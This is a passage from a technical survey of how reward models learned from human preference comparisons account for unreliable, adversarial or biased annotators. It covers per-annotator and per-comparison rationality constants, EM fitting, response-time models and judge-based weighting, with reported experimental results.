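The models differ on easy comparisons. The table compares a careful annotator with two descriptions of a less reliable one, chosen to agree with each other at a gap of 1.

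| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | Crowd-BT with η = 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 74% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92% | 76% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 76% |

An annotator with a low slope still gets obvious cases right, whereas in Crowd-BT the same annotator makes mistakes about a quarter of the time, however obvious the case. A low slope describes someone who pays attention but cannot see fine differences, while a fixed rate of reversal describes someone who often misreads the question or does not look, and the same person can do both.

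Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, argue that each annotator's constant should be a slope. In Thurstone's account, errors come from noisy perception of each option's value, so they think the natural way to extend it to unequal annotators is to vary the amount of noise between them. Annotator u perceives an option with value s as s + ε/γ_u, where ε is random noise and γ_u is that person's accuracy. Gumbel noise gives the Bradley–Terry formula with β_u = γ_u, and normal noise gives Thurstone's version with a separate accuracy for each person. Because the noise affects the perceived value of each option, not the final answer, the model also covers rankings of three or more options. Crowd-BT is hard to extend to such rankings.

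An earlier model of this type measured an annotator's quality by the variance of the noise. Chen and colleagues objected that it could not tell spammers from malicious or badly informed annotators. A variance cannot be negative, so the worst annotator that model can represent is one who answers at random. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing an annotator's accuracy, γ, to be negative. An adversary who ranks the options by C − s, for some constant C, behaves exactly like an annotator with the sign of γ reversed. The size of γ then shows how well the annotator can tell the options apart, and its sign shows whether they report the result honestly.

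To fit the model, Jin and colleagues alternate between a small step that improves the scores with the accuracies held fixed and one that improves the accuracies with the scores held fixed. For the usual noise distributions, optimizing either set alone is a convex problem, so it has no false optima, but optimizing both together is not convex. They prove that if the procedure starts close enough to the true scores and accuracies, it approaches them at a geometric rate, up to a statistical error.

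### Fitting the rewards and constants together

Shejole and colleagues fit the same logistic model as Jin and colleagues, but with a faster algorithm, which they call BoRaEM. It is an expectation–maximization (EM) method, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and choosing the parameters that fit best given those estimates. The parameters are one reward for each of K items and one constant for each of M annotators.

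For comparison i, let d_i be the reward of the chosen item minus the reward of the rejected one, and let η_i = β_j d_i for the annotator who made it. (This η has nothing to do with the rate in Crowd-BT.) The log-likelihood is the sum of log σ(η_i), and no formula gives its maximum directly. The algorithm therefore introduces an auxiliary random variable ω_i for each comparison, with a distribution called Pólya–Gamma, for which

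σ(η_i) = ½ e^(η_i/2) ∫ e^(−ω_i η_i²/2) p(ω_i) dω_i.

If ω_i were known, the comparison would contribute η_i/2 − ω_i η_i²/2 to the log-likelihood, up to a constant. This is a quadratic expression, which is easy to maximize. Since ω_i is unknown, the algorithm replaces it with its expected value under the current estimates:

κ_i = tanh(η_i/2) / (2η_i), or ¼ when η_i = 0.

This value falls from 0.25 at η_i = 0 to 0.19 at η_i = 2 and 0.10 at η_i = 5. Up to a constant, the resulting sum of quadratics never exceeds the true log-likelihood and equals it at the current estimates. Any change from those estimates that increases the sum therefore also increases the likelihood.

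With the rewards held fixed, each annotator's constant has a closed formula:

β_j = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²),

where both sums run over that annotator's comparisons. The numerator adds up the reward gaps and counts them as negative when the annotator chose the worse item. Suppose an annotator made ten comparisons, each with a gap of 1, and chose the better item eight times. The numerator is 8 − 2 = 6. Starting from β = 0.8, repeated updates give 1.26, 1.36 and 1.38, and approach 1.386, the value at which the model predicts 80 percent correct choices. An annotator who is right as often as wrong gets 0, and one who is wrong more often gets a negative constant.

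With the constants held fixed, the best rewards solve a system of K linear equations, Hr = b. The entry of b for an item is half the sum of the constants of annotators who chose it, minus half the sum for those who rejected it. A spammer with β = 0 therefore contributes nothing, and a negative constant reverses an adversary's vote. Each comparison adds β_j² κ_i to the diagonal entries of H for its two items and subtracts the same amount from the two entries that link them. The solution is unique if the rewards must sum to zero and comparisons by annotators with non-zero constants connect all the items.

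The algorithm repeats these two updates several times before it recomputes the κ_i. Shejole and colleagues start all rewards at 0 and all constants at 0.8, so the rewards must be updated first. While every gap is zero, the formula for β_j is undefined or, with the regularization described below, sets every constant to 0, and the algorithm would stay at that point.

After each round, the program shifts the rewards so that their average is 0, divides them by their root-mean-square size and multiplies the constants by the same number. This fixes the unit by convention, so the constant measures how much an annotator's log-odds change when the gap between two items' rewards grows by one standard deviation of all the items' rewards. An annotator with the same perception of quality would get a higher constant on items that vary widely in quality than on items of similar quality, so constants from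 two datasets are not comparable.

The method also needs regularization, because an annotator who chose the better item in all ten comparisons would have no finite best value of β_j. Shejole and colleagues add a normal prior on each constant, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the example above, with eight correct choices out of ten, this reduces the estimate from 1.39 to about 0.90. With 80 out of 100, it reduces the estimate to 1.31. Because the prior is centred on 0 rather than on a typical annotator's constant, someone who has answered only a few questions gets an estimate closer to a spammer's than their answers alone would give.

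### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Under the general theory of EM, the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the fit. This point may not be the best fit overall.

Shejole and colleagues add a theorem about the inner problem, in which the algorithm chooses rewards and constants given the current κ_i. The products β_j r(item) form a rank-one matrix, a table with M rows and K columns in which every row is a multiple of every other. Choosing rewards and constants therefore amounts to recovering such a matrix from linear measurements, and existing results show when matrix recovery of this kind has no bad local optima. Under the theorem's conditions, every local optimum of the inner problem lies within a stated distance of the best one. The theorem does not bound the distance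 between the final estimates and the annotators' actual constants.

The theorem's conditions are also very restrictive. It assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and constants between −1 and 1. The product of an annotator's constant and the reward gap between two items is then at most 0.2, so no annotator picks the better item more than 55 percent of the time. Changing units does not relax this limit, because it applies to the product. The program that produced the results does not stay within the limit, since it scales the rewards to a root-mean-square size of 1.

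Two further conditions of the proof can't both hold. The proof assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a cycle, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Each annotator can then make at most K − 1 comparisons, so all annotators together make fewer than M × K. But the proof also requires more than a certain multiple of M × K comparisons, and its constants put that multiple in the millions. The face-age dataset described below has about 250,000 comparisons, less than 1 percent of M × K. The case for the algorithm therefore rests on its results and the ordinary guarantee for EM.

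### Results on face ages and reading difficulty

Shejole and colleagues tested the algorithm on two public datasets for which the right order is known. In the first, 4,091 annotators made 250,249 comparisons of face photographs and said who looked older. In the second, 624 annotators made 11,763 comparisons of how hard text passages were to read. They measured accuracy as the share of item pairs that the fitted rewards put in the right order.

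| Model | Annotators differ in | Face ages | Reading difficulty | Time on face ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | nothing | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| Crowd-BT | rate of reversed answers | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| Jin and colleagues, logistic | slope | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| Jin and colleagues, normal | slope | 79.17% | 69.30% | 41 s |
| Shejole and colleagues | slope | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

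Giving each annotator a separate constant raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on face ages and by about 1.5 points on reading difficulty, where Crowd-BT does better still. Neither result settles whether a low slope or a fixed rate of reversal describes annotators better, because the differences among the annotator-specific models are small and the accuracies are reported without margins of error. The new algorithm's clearest advantage over the older ones is its speed.

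The gain on face ages may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed annotators who did badly on test pairs with a large age difference. Those were the people whose answers most needed a lower weight. The result suggests that separate constants add little on such a task for a developer who already screens annotators with test questions.

To see what happens without screening, Shejole and colleagues added up to 80 artificial spammers for every 100 original annotators, with the same expected number of comparisons each. Some spammers chose at random, some always chose the option on one side of the screen, and some deliberately reversed the answer. As the number of spammers grew, the models with a slope for each annotator lost the least accuracy, Crowd-BT lost somewhat more, and plain Bradley–Terry became substantially less accurate.

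Adversaries damage pooled data more than annotators who choose at random. Suppose ordinary annotators choose the better option in a pair 95 percent of the time. If there are 80 random choosers for every 100 ordinary annotators, 75 percent of the pooled answers favor the better option, which still gives a clear order after enough comparisons. If the 80 are instead adversaries who reverse the ordinary annotators' judgments, the share falls to 55 percent, and the evidence almost cancels out. A model that allows negative constants can still use the adversaries' answers by treating them as evidence for the opposite choice.

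In fully simulated data, Shejole and colleagues first drew the annotators' constants evenly between −1 and 1. Plain Bradley–Terry did badly even with 100,000 comparisons, because helpful and adversarial annotators cancelled each other out. When they drew the constants between 0 and 1, so that nobody was adversarial, the result depended on the amount of data. With 2,000 comparisons from 500 annotators, or four each, the annotator-specific models ranked the items somewhat worse than plain Bradley–Terry. Four answers are too few to estimate a person's reliability well, and weighting annotators wrongly can be worse than weighting them equally.

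Shejole and colleagues also say that Crowd-BT needs test questions with known answers to get started, but Chen and colleagues, who invented the method, suggest using such questions only when spammers and malicious annotators are common. They suggest starting every annotator at η = 1 as long as the average annotator is better than a spammer.

### Predicting the constant from an annotator's background

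Developers often have only a few comparisons from each person, and they may want to weight the answers of someone new. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, address both problems by making the constant a function of what is known about the annotator:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ₁ψ₁(x) + γ₂ψ₂(x) + …

Here x is the annotator's background, such as age or fluency in English, and the functions ψ turn it into numbers. The coefficients γ are unknown, but the first term, ψ₀(x), has a known coefficient of 1. Without this term, doubling all the rewards and halving all the γ's would not change the model's predictions. Because halving the γ's does not halve ψ₀(x), only one scale for the rewards fits the data.

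The offset is a choice of unit, like the rescaling in the algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, and does not measure the absolute level. The background feature used as the offset must be positively related to consistency. If it were unrelated, its true coefficient would be 0, and no choice of unit could make it 1. If the relation were negative, the fit would reverse the sign of every reward.

The reward is a weighted sum of features of the question and answer, with weights θ, and the fitting alternates between the two sets of unknowns. For each comparison, the algorithm computes the surprise, which is the annotator's actual choice (1 or 0) minus the probability that the model gave to a 1. It then takes two steps:

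1. Change θ in proportion to surprise × β(x) × the difference in features between the two answers.
2. Change γ in proportion to surprise × the reward gap × the annotator's background features.

In the first step, choices made by groups with a high coefficient β(x) change the rewards more. In the second, a group's coefficient rises if its members choose the higher-scoring answer more often than the model predicted.

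Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the estimates approach the true values if the algorithm starts close enough to them and if the annotators' backgrounds are only weakly related to the material they judge. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards, widened because the constants are also estimates. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95 percent intervals contained the true parameters 94.8 to 95.8 percent of the time.

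They then applied the method to PRISM, the collection that includes the question about the South African president. It has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who scored the answers of several language models. Liu, Lu and Sun turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, or about 28 per person, and computed the answers' features with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the estimated coefficients, each relative to a baseline group, were:

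| Background | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Age 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Lives in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Unsure whether they have used one directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

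The intervals are probably too narrow. The theory treats the comparisons as independent, but each person made about 28 of them, and people of the same age and country still differ. The number of people limits what the data can show about age groups, and there were only 1,500 people for the 42,306 comparisons.

Liu, Lu and Sun also used the intervals to choose among answers. Their cautious version of best-of-n sampling returns the answer whose reward has the highest lower confidence limit, so an answer with a high but very uncertain reward may not be chosen. They generated up to 128 answers to each of 805 questions and scored the selected answers with a separate, larger reward model. The cautious version scored higher than the ordinary one in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin. For example, with 128 answers and no other adjustments, the cautious version scored 249.7 and the ordinary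 one 244.3.

These results support taking uncertainty into account, but they do not show whether β should vary between people, because both versions used the same reward model with the same background-dependent constants. Testing that would require comparing this reward model with one that has a single β.

### Weighting people by demographic group

A model of this kind gives some groups more influence over the reward than others. If an annotator's other traits imply β = 1, a coefficient of 0.283 for being 55 to 64 years old raises β to 1.283, and each of their answers counts for more in the update of θ. A careful person in a group with a low coefficient loses influence because of how other members of the group answered. Many people would object to this on principle, especially where the reward model determines how a widely used product behaves for everyone.

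The usual defence is that if everyone shares one reward function and some groups report it with more noise, giving noisy reports less weight produces a better estimate of what everyone wants. The groups given less weight also benefit, because equal weights would make the estimate less accurate without protecting them.

The defence fails if the groups want different things. Suppose that in each pair one answer is more accurate and one is briefer, and that the two qualities are unrelated. A group that cares only about accuracy makes 80 percent of the comparisons, and a group that cares only about brevity makes the other 20 percent. All annotators follow their own criterion 88 percent of the time, so the two groups are equally consistent. With unlimited data, a reward model with a single constant gives brevity about a third of the weight of accuracy. If each group has its own constant, the best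 fit sets the smaller group's constant to 0 and gives brevity no weight. The likelihood improves because the model describes the larger group perfectly and models the smaller group's choices as random.

The same thing can happen to an individual with unusual preferences when each annotator has a separate constant. When the model uses background information, a whole group can lose influence, including members who have not yet answered any questions. We cannot tell from the PRISM coefficients whether people aged 55 to 64 read the answers more carefully or had tastes closer to the shared reward that the model fitted.

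Developers can reduce the risk by leaving out traits such as age, sex and nationality and keeping those with a plausible link to skill, such as familiarity with the task. They can also estimate each person's constant from that person's own answers and pull it towards the average of all annotators rather than the average of a group. Neither measure helps if the annotators do not share the same reward. In their survey of the field, Liu and colleagues therefore see the main difficulty as deciding whether to estimate an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust combination.

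### Payments as a way to fix the level

All the methods so far fix the overall level of β by convention. This is enough for ranking items or comparing annotators, but not for measuring a reward gap in an outside unit. *Active teacher selection* solved this by using a reward gap that the researcher already knew. Money can provide such a gap without anyone knowing a reward function in advance.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who has to divide a burden among people with private costs. In its example, a grid operator asks households to shift their heating or laundry to other times of day. Households cannot easily state what this costs them, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer. The planner has to add these costs across households, so they must all be in the same unit. The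 main analysis assumes that every household's β is known and sets it to 1, but an appendix shows how to estimate it.

A household's utility is the payment it receives minus its cost. If schedule A pays Δp more than schedule B and costs the household Δc more, the household prefers A with probability

σ(β_i(Δp − Δc)).

The planner first asks for comparisons in which the payments are equal. The planner can estimate only the product β_i × Δc from these, as in any Bradley–Terry model. The planner then offers two identical schedules with different payments. The costs cancel, so the probability of choosing the higher payment is σ(β_i Δp), where Δp is the known difference in payment. Suppose a household chooses the schedule that pays one euro more 88 percent of the time, so its β is 2 per euro. If the first stage gave a product of 3 for some pair of schedules, the difference in cost between them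 is 1.50 euros.

The method works badly for people whose choices are close to random. The planner divides by the estimated β_i, and Landolt and colleagues show that the error in the estimated costs grows in proportion to 1/β_i. An error of 0.05 in the estimate of β_i hardly matters if the true value is 2, but if the true value is 0.1, it can make the costs appear twice as large as they are.

In a model with shared rewards, the comparisons already determine the ratios between annotators' constants. Measuring one annotator's constant this way therefore fixes the constants of everyone whose data are connected to that annotator's.

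Lotteries can serve the same purpose. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate a person's utility for sums of money together with the scale of the errors, which is 1/β. They set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1, so the gap between them is the unit of utility. The method assumes that people judge lotteries by their expected utility. A 60 percent chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, is then worth 0.6, and a 40 percent chance is worth 0.4, whatever the person thinks of the outcomes in between. Someone who picks the better of these two lotteries 73 percent of the time has β × 0.2 = 1, so β = 5.

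Both approaches assume that a person's β is the same for the calibration questions as for the questions that matter. Liu and colleagues raise a related objection to all models with one constant per annotator, since the same person may be very reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others. Identical schedules with different payments are an extreme case. Someone who can hardly tell two heating schedules apart will still see at once that two euros is more than one. The planner would then greatly overestimate that household's β and, after dividing by it, greatly underestimate its cost. Landolt and colleagues chose identical schedules to simplify the mathematics and note that any pair would do in principle. With two different schedules, the household would have to weigh the money against the inconvenience, which is much closer to the judgment the planner wants to calibrate.

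## The view that the constant should change with the comparison

Giving each annotator one constant implies that a person judges every kind of question equally well. A nurse may reliably pick the better of two answers about wound care and be close to guessing between two proofs in number theory. A misleading question can also trip her up in her own subject. On this view, the constant should therefore change with the comparison k:

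P(A preferred to B in comparison k) = σ(β_k(r(A) − r(B))).

Researchers have set β_k using the estimated difficulty of the comparison, the value at stake, the time an annotator takes, or a language model's evaluation of the chosen answer. Some of these methods describe how people choose, while others only change how strongly a label affects training. The two kinds are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike.

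### Hard comparisons and small gaps

People agree less on hard comparisons, which seems to support this view. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained language models to write summaries and measured how often its researchers agreed with one another when comparing them. They agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, where a person had written one of the summaries.

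A single value of β can explain this difference. If two people independently pick the better summary with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 65 percent then corresponds to p of about 0.77, and 80 percent to about 0.89. In the Bradley–Terry model, β times the reward gap is about 1.2 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. Two summaries from the same model are probably close in quality, so the lower product could come from a smaller reward gap rather than a smaller β.

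Better support comes from the comparisons that the researchers discussed with each other, where agreement was about 95 percent. Discussion can make people defer to a colleague, but it can also show them something they had missed, in which case their first answers understated the gap.

The case for varying β rests on comparisons in which one answer is much better but people fail to see it. Suppose two answers recommend doses of a drug and one is wrong by a factor of ten. Annotators without medical training may choose at random. With a constant β, the reward model can fit such choices only by giving the answers similar rewards. A low β for this comparison lets the model fit the same choices while keeping the rewards far apart.

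Developers cannot tell from the labels which explanation is right. If each comparison can have any positive β_k, then any rewards that put each pair in the right order fit the labels perfectly, because β_k can equal the observed log-odds divided by the difference between the two rewards. Only the order of the rewards is identifiable. Developers therefore have to tie β_k to something other than the labels, much as others have tied β to an annotator's background.

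### Difficulty and values

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, write that reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness, partly because annotators have limited knowledge and resources. They doubt that it is practical at scale to ask only easy questions, give annotators an AI assistant or rely mainly on AI feedback. Instead, they adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how well they expect an annotator's feedback to match the annotator's true values. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe this as a β that depends on difficulty, which can be estimated from a model's prediction or from signals such as time spent. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, Singhal and colleagues'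 preference models gave more weight to factuality than those trained with existing methods.

Suppose, for example, that correct facts raise the log-odds of choosing an answer by 2 on easy questions but only by 0.2 on hard ones, where annotators cannot check them, and that greater length adds 0.5 on both. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions and one constant, a least-squares fit to these log-odds gives facts a weight of 1.1 and length a weight of 0.5. If β is instead 1 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones, the weights become 2.0 and 0.54, so facts count nearly four times as much as length instead of about twice as much.

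This depends on the easy questions. If the hard questions were fitted alone with β = 0.1, length would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The easy questions prevent this because the same weights have to fit both kinds of question.

A β based on difficulty is a model of the annotator. It has the same value whichever answer the annotator picks, so the probabilities of the two choices still add up to 1. The model's accuracy depends on the estimate of difficulty.

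Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, learn the constant during training. They sort judgments into value groups, using the reasons annotators give, an expert list of values or the annotators' social background. Each group has a learned temperature. If a judgment belongs to a set of groups S, they average the temperatures of those groups to get u(S), and the model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A, S) − r(B, S))/u(S)).

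So 1/u(S) replaces β. When the groups are based on reasons or on a list of values, they are groups of judgments rather than people, so the same person can have a different β when a different value is involved.

The rewards also depend on S, which makes the temperatures hard to interpret, because doubling a group's temperature and all its rewards leaves every probability unchanged. Training still settles on particular temperatures because the groups share most of one network and the loss penalizes large group-specific components. But a high temperature does not necessarily mean that people judge carelessly when that value is involved.

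Parappan and Henao tested the method on a public set of about 169,000 comparisons of assistants' answers. The method predicted 64 percent of preferences correctly, against 63 percent for a model with a separate output layer for each value group and 61 percent for a model trained on majority labels. They also plotted observed frequencies against predicted probabilities within each group, where the ideal slope is 1. The average slope was 1.00 for their model, 0.96 with separate output layers and 1.13 with majority labels. The gains are small and combine the effects of the temperatures and the group-specific rewards.

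### What response time can reveal

The time an annotator takes is a cheap second measurement. The drift-diffusion model from psychology explains both the choice and its timing. In the version that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use, evidence for A over B starts at 0 and drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses A if the total first reaches a barrier at a, and B if it first reaches −a. This gives

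P(A preferred to B) = σ(2a × gap),

mean time = a × tanh(a × gap)/gap, or a² when the gap is 0.

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2a. In this model, a high β comes from caution. A person with a distant barrier waits for more evidence, takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

The two formulas together determine β and the gap separately. Suppose two annotators each choose A 88 percent of the time on some pair, so that β × gap is 2 for both and their choices alone cannot distinguish them. One takes 1 second on average and the other 4 seconds, not counting the time to read the question. If the random fluctuations have variance 1 per second, the first annotator has a β of about 2.3 and a gap of 0.87, and the second has a β of about 4.6 and a gap of 0.44.

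But the calculation assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If the drift, the barrier and the standard deviation of the fluctuations all double, neither the choices nor the times change. A person who sees a large difference through a lot of noise therefore can't be distinguished from one who sees a small difference clearly. Response time separates caution from the clarity of the evidence, but it can't by itself separate an annotator's skill from the true gap, as the drug-dose example requires.

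Skill varies from person to person. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a perceptual experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel, in which the true gap between the options is an objective quantity. The same gap affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Each response time carried only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, and a single label carried essentially none, so a developer would need many response times to learn much about one comparison.

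Speed is also an ambiguous sign of how strong a preference is unless accuracy is known. With a = 0.5 and a gap of 1, a person picks the better option 73 percent of the time and takes 0.23 units of time on average. With a = 1 and a gap of 3, a person picks it 99.8 percent of the time and takes 0.33 units. A hasty answer can therefore come sooner than a careful answer to an obvious question, so a rule that treats every quick answer as a strong preference would overstate the preferences of people who rush.

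Most proposed methods use response times to learn the gap and leave β fixed. Sawarni and colleagues set a = 1 in their main analysis and show that if a is unknown, the same method learns the gap divided by a. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the barriers at ½ and −½, which is the same as β = 1. It proves that a model that learns from examples in its prompt cannot always adapt to a new type of person from choices alone, and that adding response times removes the obstacle. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) does estimate the barrier, jointly with the average drift across the population, from anonymous choices and response times. However, it aims to learn the average reward and does not estimate a separate β for each comparison.

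Response times can greatly improve estimates of the gap. When one option is much better, nearly everyone picks it, so another choice adds little information, but the speed of the choice still depends on the gap. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times help when preferences are strong. The variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues imply that using choices alone takes about 1.8 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision when the gap is 1, and about 34 times as many when it is 3.

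These figures depend on the drift-diffusion model being correct and on developers knowing how much of the response time was spent reading. Reading time is roughly constant for simple images, but for text it varies with the length and difficulty of the answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed instead of modelling the decision process, and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps. Ranking within one annotator removes differences in speed between annotators, but it attributes all the remaining variation to the reward gap and so ignores any change in the annotator's care from one comparison to the next.

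On simulated data, their method used 61 to 83 percent of the comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On MultiPref, a dataset of real text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, ranking by response time did badly. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the recorded times were unsuitable, because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, fill in categories and write justifications. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed worked much better and raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. However, agreement costs more to collect, and it again reflects both the gap and the annotators' consistency.

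### Per-example scales that do not describe annotators

Several methods for training language models also give each comparison its own scale but have a different purpose. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, vary the constant that DPO papers call β, which is the KL penalty strength τ. Their rule for comparison i is

τ_i = [1 + α(M_i − M₀)]τ₀.

M_i is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, as the model in training currently estimates them. M₀ is a running average of these gaps, τ₀ is the usual setting of the scale, and α controls how much the scale varies. The aim is to update the model more on close pairs and less on pairs it already separates easily.

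This rule does not measure anything about the annotator. With α = 0.5 and M₀ = 0.5, a label that agrees with the model by a gap of 1 gets a scale of 1.25τ₀. If the annotator had picked the other answer, M_i would be −1 and the scale would be 0.25τ₀. A label therefore starts with a smaller scale because it disagrees with the model, whether the annotator or the model is mistaken.

The per-example version also performed poorly. Wu and colleagues mixed ordinary comparisons with artificial ones whose rejected answers came from a weaker model. When 40 percent of the data were artificial, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 29.2 percent of the time with ordinary DPO and 16.8 percent with a separate scale for each comparison. A single scale for each batch, based on the batch's average gap, gave 34.9 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute the per-example version's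 poor result to outliers, which it gives extreme scales. They recommend the batch version, which cannot reflect how reliable any one comparison is.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, learn a scale s for each pair along with the rewards. Their loss is

−s log σ(gap/s) + ρs,

where gap is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and ρ is a setting. They prove that for an ambiguous pair the best s is the smallest allowed value, and for a clear pair the largest. The best gap is s times the log-odds of the preference. For example, let s range from 0.1 to 5 and let ρ = −0.4. A pair on which people favour A 60 percent of the time gets a gap of 0.04 instead of the usual 0.41, and a pair on which they favour A 95 percent of the time gets 14.7 instead of 2.9.

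Since 1/s replaces β, this means β = 10 for the ambiguous pair and β = 0.2 for the clear one. This would be backwards as a description of people, because a higher β means more rational choices. Hong and colleagues don't present it as one. They say that s is used to train the reward function and does not correspond to a temperature, and they discard it after training. They use it to spread rewards out more widely where preferences are clear, which can help the reinforcement learning that follows.

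### Lowering β when the chosen answer looks biased

Horter and colleagues want β to fall when a cognitive bias has probably influenced a choice. One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is 31, very bright and concerned with social justice, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

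For each label, a language model acting as a judge produces a score D between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that a bias influenced the choice. The reward model then uses

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β changes around it. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A score of 0.3 therefore gives β = 0.95, and a score of 0.5 gives β = 0.05. With such a steep curve, the method comes close to keeping some labels and deleting others.

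The score depends on which answer the annotator chose. Someone who correctly picks "bank teller" keeps a high β, even though the question misleads most people. Horter and colleagues argue that such answers are especially valuable, and that a β based only on the question's difficulty would discard them.

They tested this on CogBias, a collection of multiple-choice questions about cognitive biases, from which they removed stereotyping, leaving 29 kinds of bias. For each question they kept the least biased and the most biased option. They generated the labels rather than collecting them from people, with three in favour of the biased answer and one in favour of the unbiased answer for every question. They trained a reward model based on Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and used its rewards to fine-tune Mistral-7B. They then measured how often the fine-tuned model gave the unbiased answer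 to 2,900 held-out questions. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B did so 42.4 percent of the time.

| Biased labels for each unbiased label | Unbiased answers with β = 1 | Unbiased answers with β from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each unbiased one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, and neither did a random β. For the fixed values, this follows from the units argument, since they rescale the reward gap without changing its sign. A random β is unrelated to which answer is right, so the biased labels still outweigh the unbiased ones.

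The method also improved a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8 percent before training to 60.0 percent after. The Mistral model's score on a general test of truthfulness did not fall significantly.

### How much the result depends on the judge

In CogBias, another version of Mistral-7B served as the judge. It compared the two answers in both orders and indicated which was more biased. It was right on 82.2 percent of validation questions, almost the same as the trained model's 82.7 percent when each question had one label in each direction. In that case the labels cancel out, and the judge alone determines which answer the reward model scores higher. With three biased labels to one, most of the labels on every question pick the wrong answer, and all the useful information comes from the judge.

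The experiment therefore shows that a judge's opinion can override a biased majority, but not that combining the judge with human labels works better than using the judge alone. Comparing the method with a reward model trained directly on the judge's preferences would test this, as would comparing it with one trained after deleting the labels that the judge distrusts. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β and with the untrained model.

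Results also varied widely between biases around the average of 67.6 percent. For each of the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, the share of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with training at β = 1. For the four on which it was less than 55 percent accurate, the share rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues stress that even a useless judge did not make the results worse, but the comparison model was already wrong about 98 percent of the time, so they had little room to worsen.

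They also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83 to 57 percent. They then divided the average difference in β when the judge was right by the average difference when it was wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12, and they interpret a ratio above 1 as more benefit than harm. They did not train new models on the recalculated values of β. A ratio slightly above 1 may not be enough when biased labels outnumber unbiased ones by three to one.

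For some biases, the judge systematically identified the wrong answer as the biased one. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to detect this and reversed the judge's scores for those biases. This took only 580 examples for 29 biases, but it also requires knowing which bias each question might trigger. The researchers also chose k and θ using validation questions with known answers. Ordinary preference data include neither known answers nor the bias each question might trigger.

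The second dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, with 21 of them in the test set. The judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the more biased answer 98.0 percent of the time, so it needed no calibration. The trained model gave the unbiased answer 49.2 percent of the time, compared with 9 to 10 percent for the baselines. It scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but with so few test questions this difference could be due to chance. Even with an almost perfect judge, the final model was not good, perhaps because there were only about 160 training questions. On 100 CogBias questions about anchoring, where people stick too closely to a first piece of information, the model trained on BRU scored 44.3 percent and the untrained model 37.7 percent. This suggests that some of what it learned carried over.

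### How one label can outweigh three

Take one pair with three labels for the biased answer at β = 0.1 and one for the unbiased answer at β = 0.9. Let d be the reward of the unbiased answer minus that of the biased one. The loss is

−log σ(0.9d) − 3 log σ(−0.1d).

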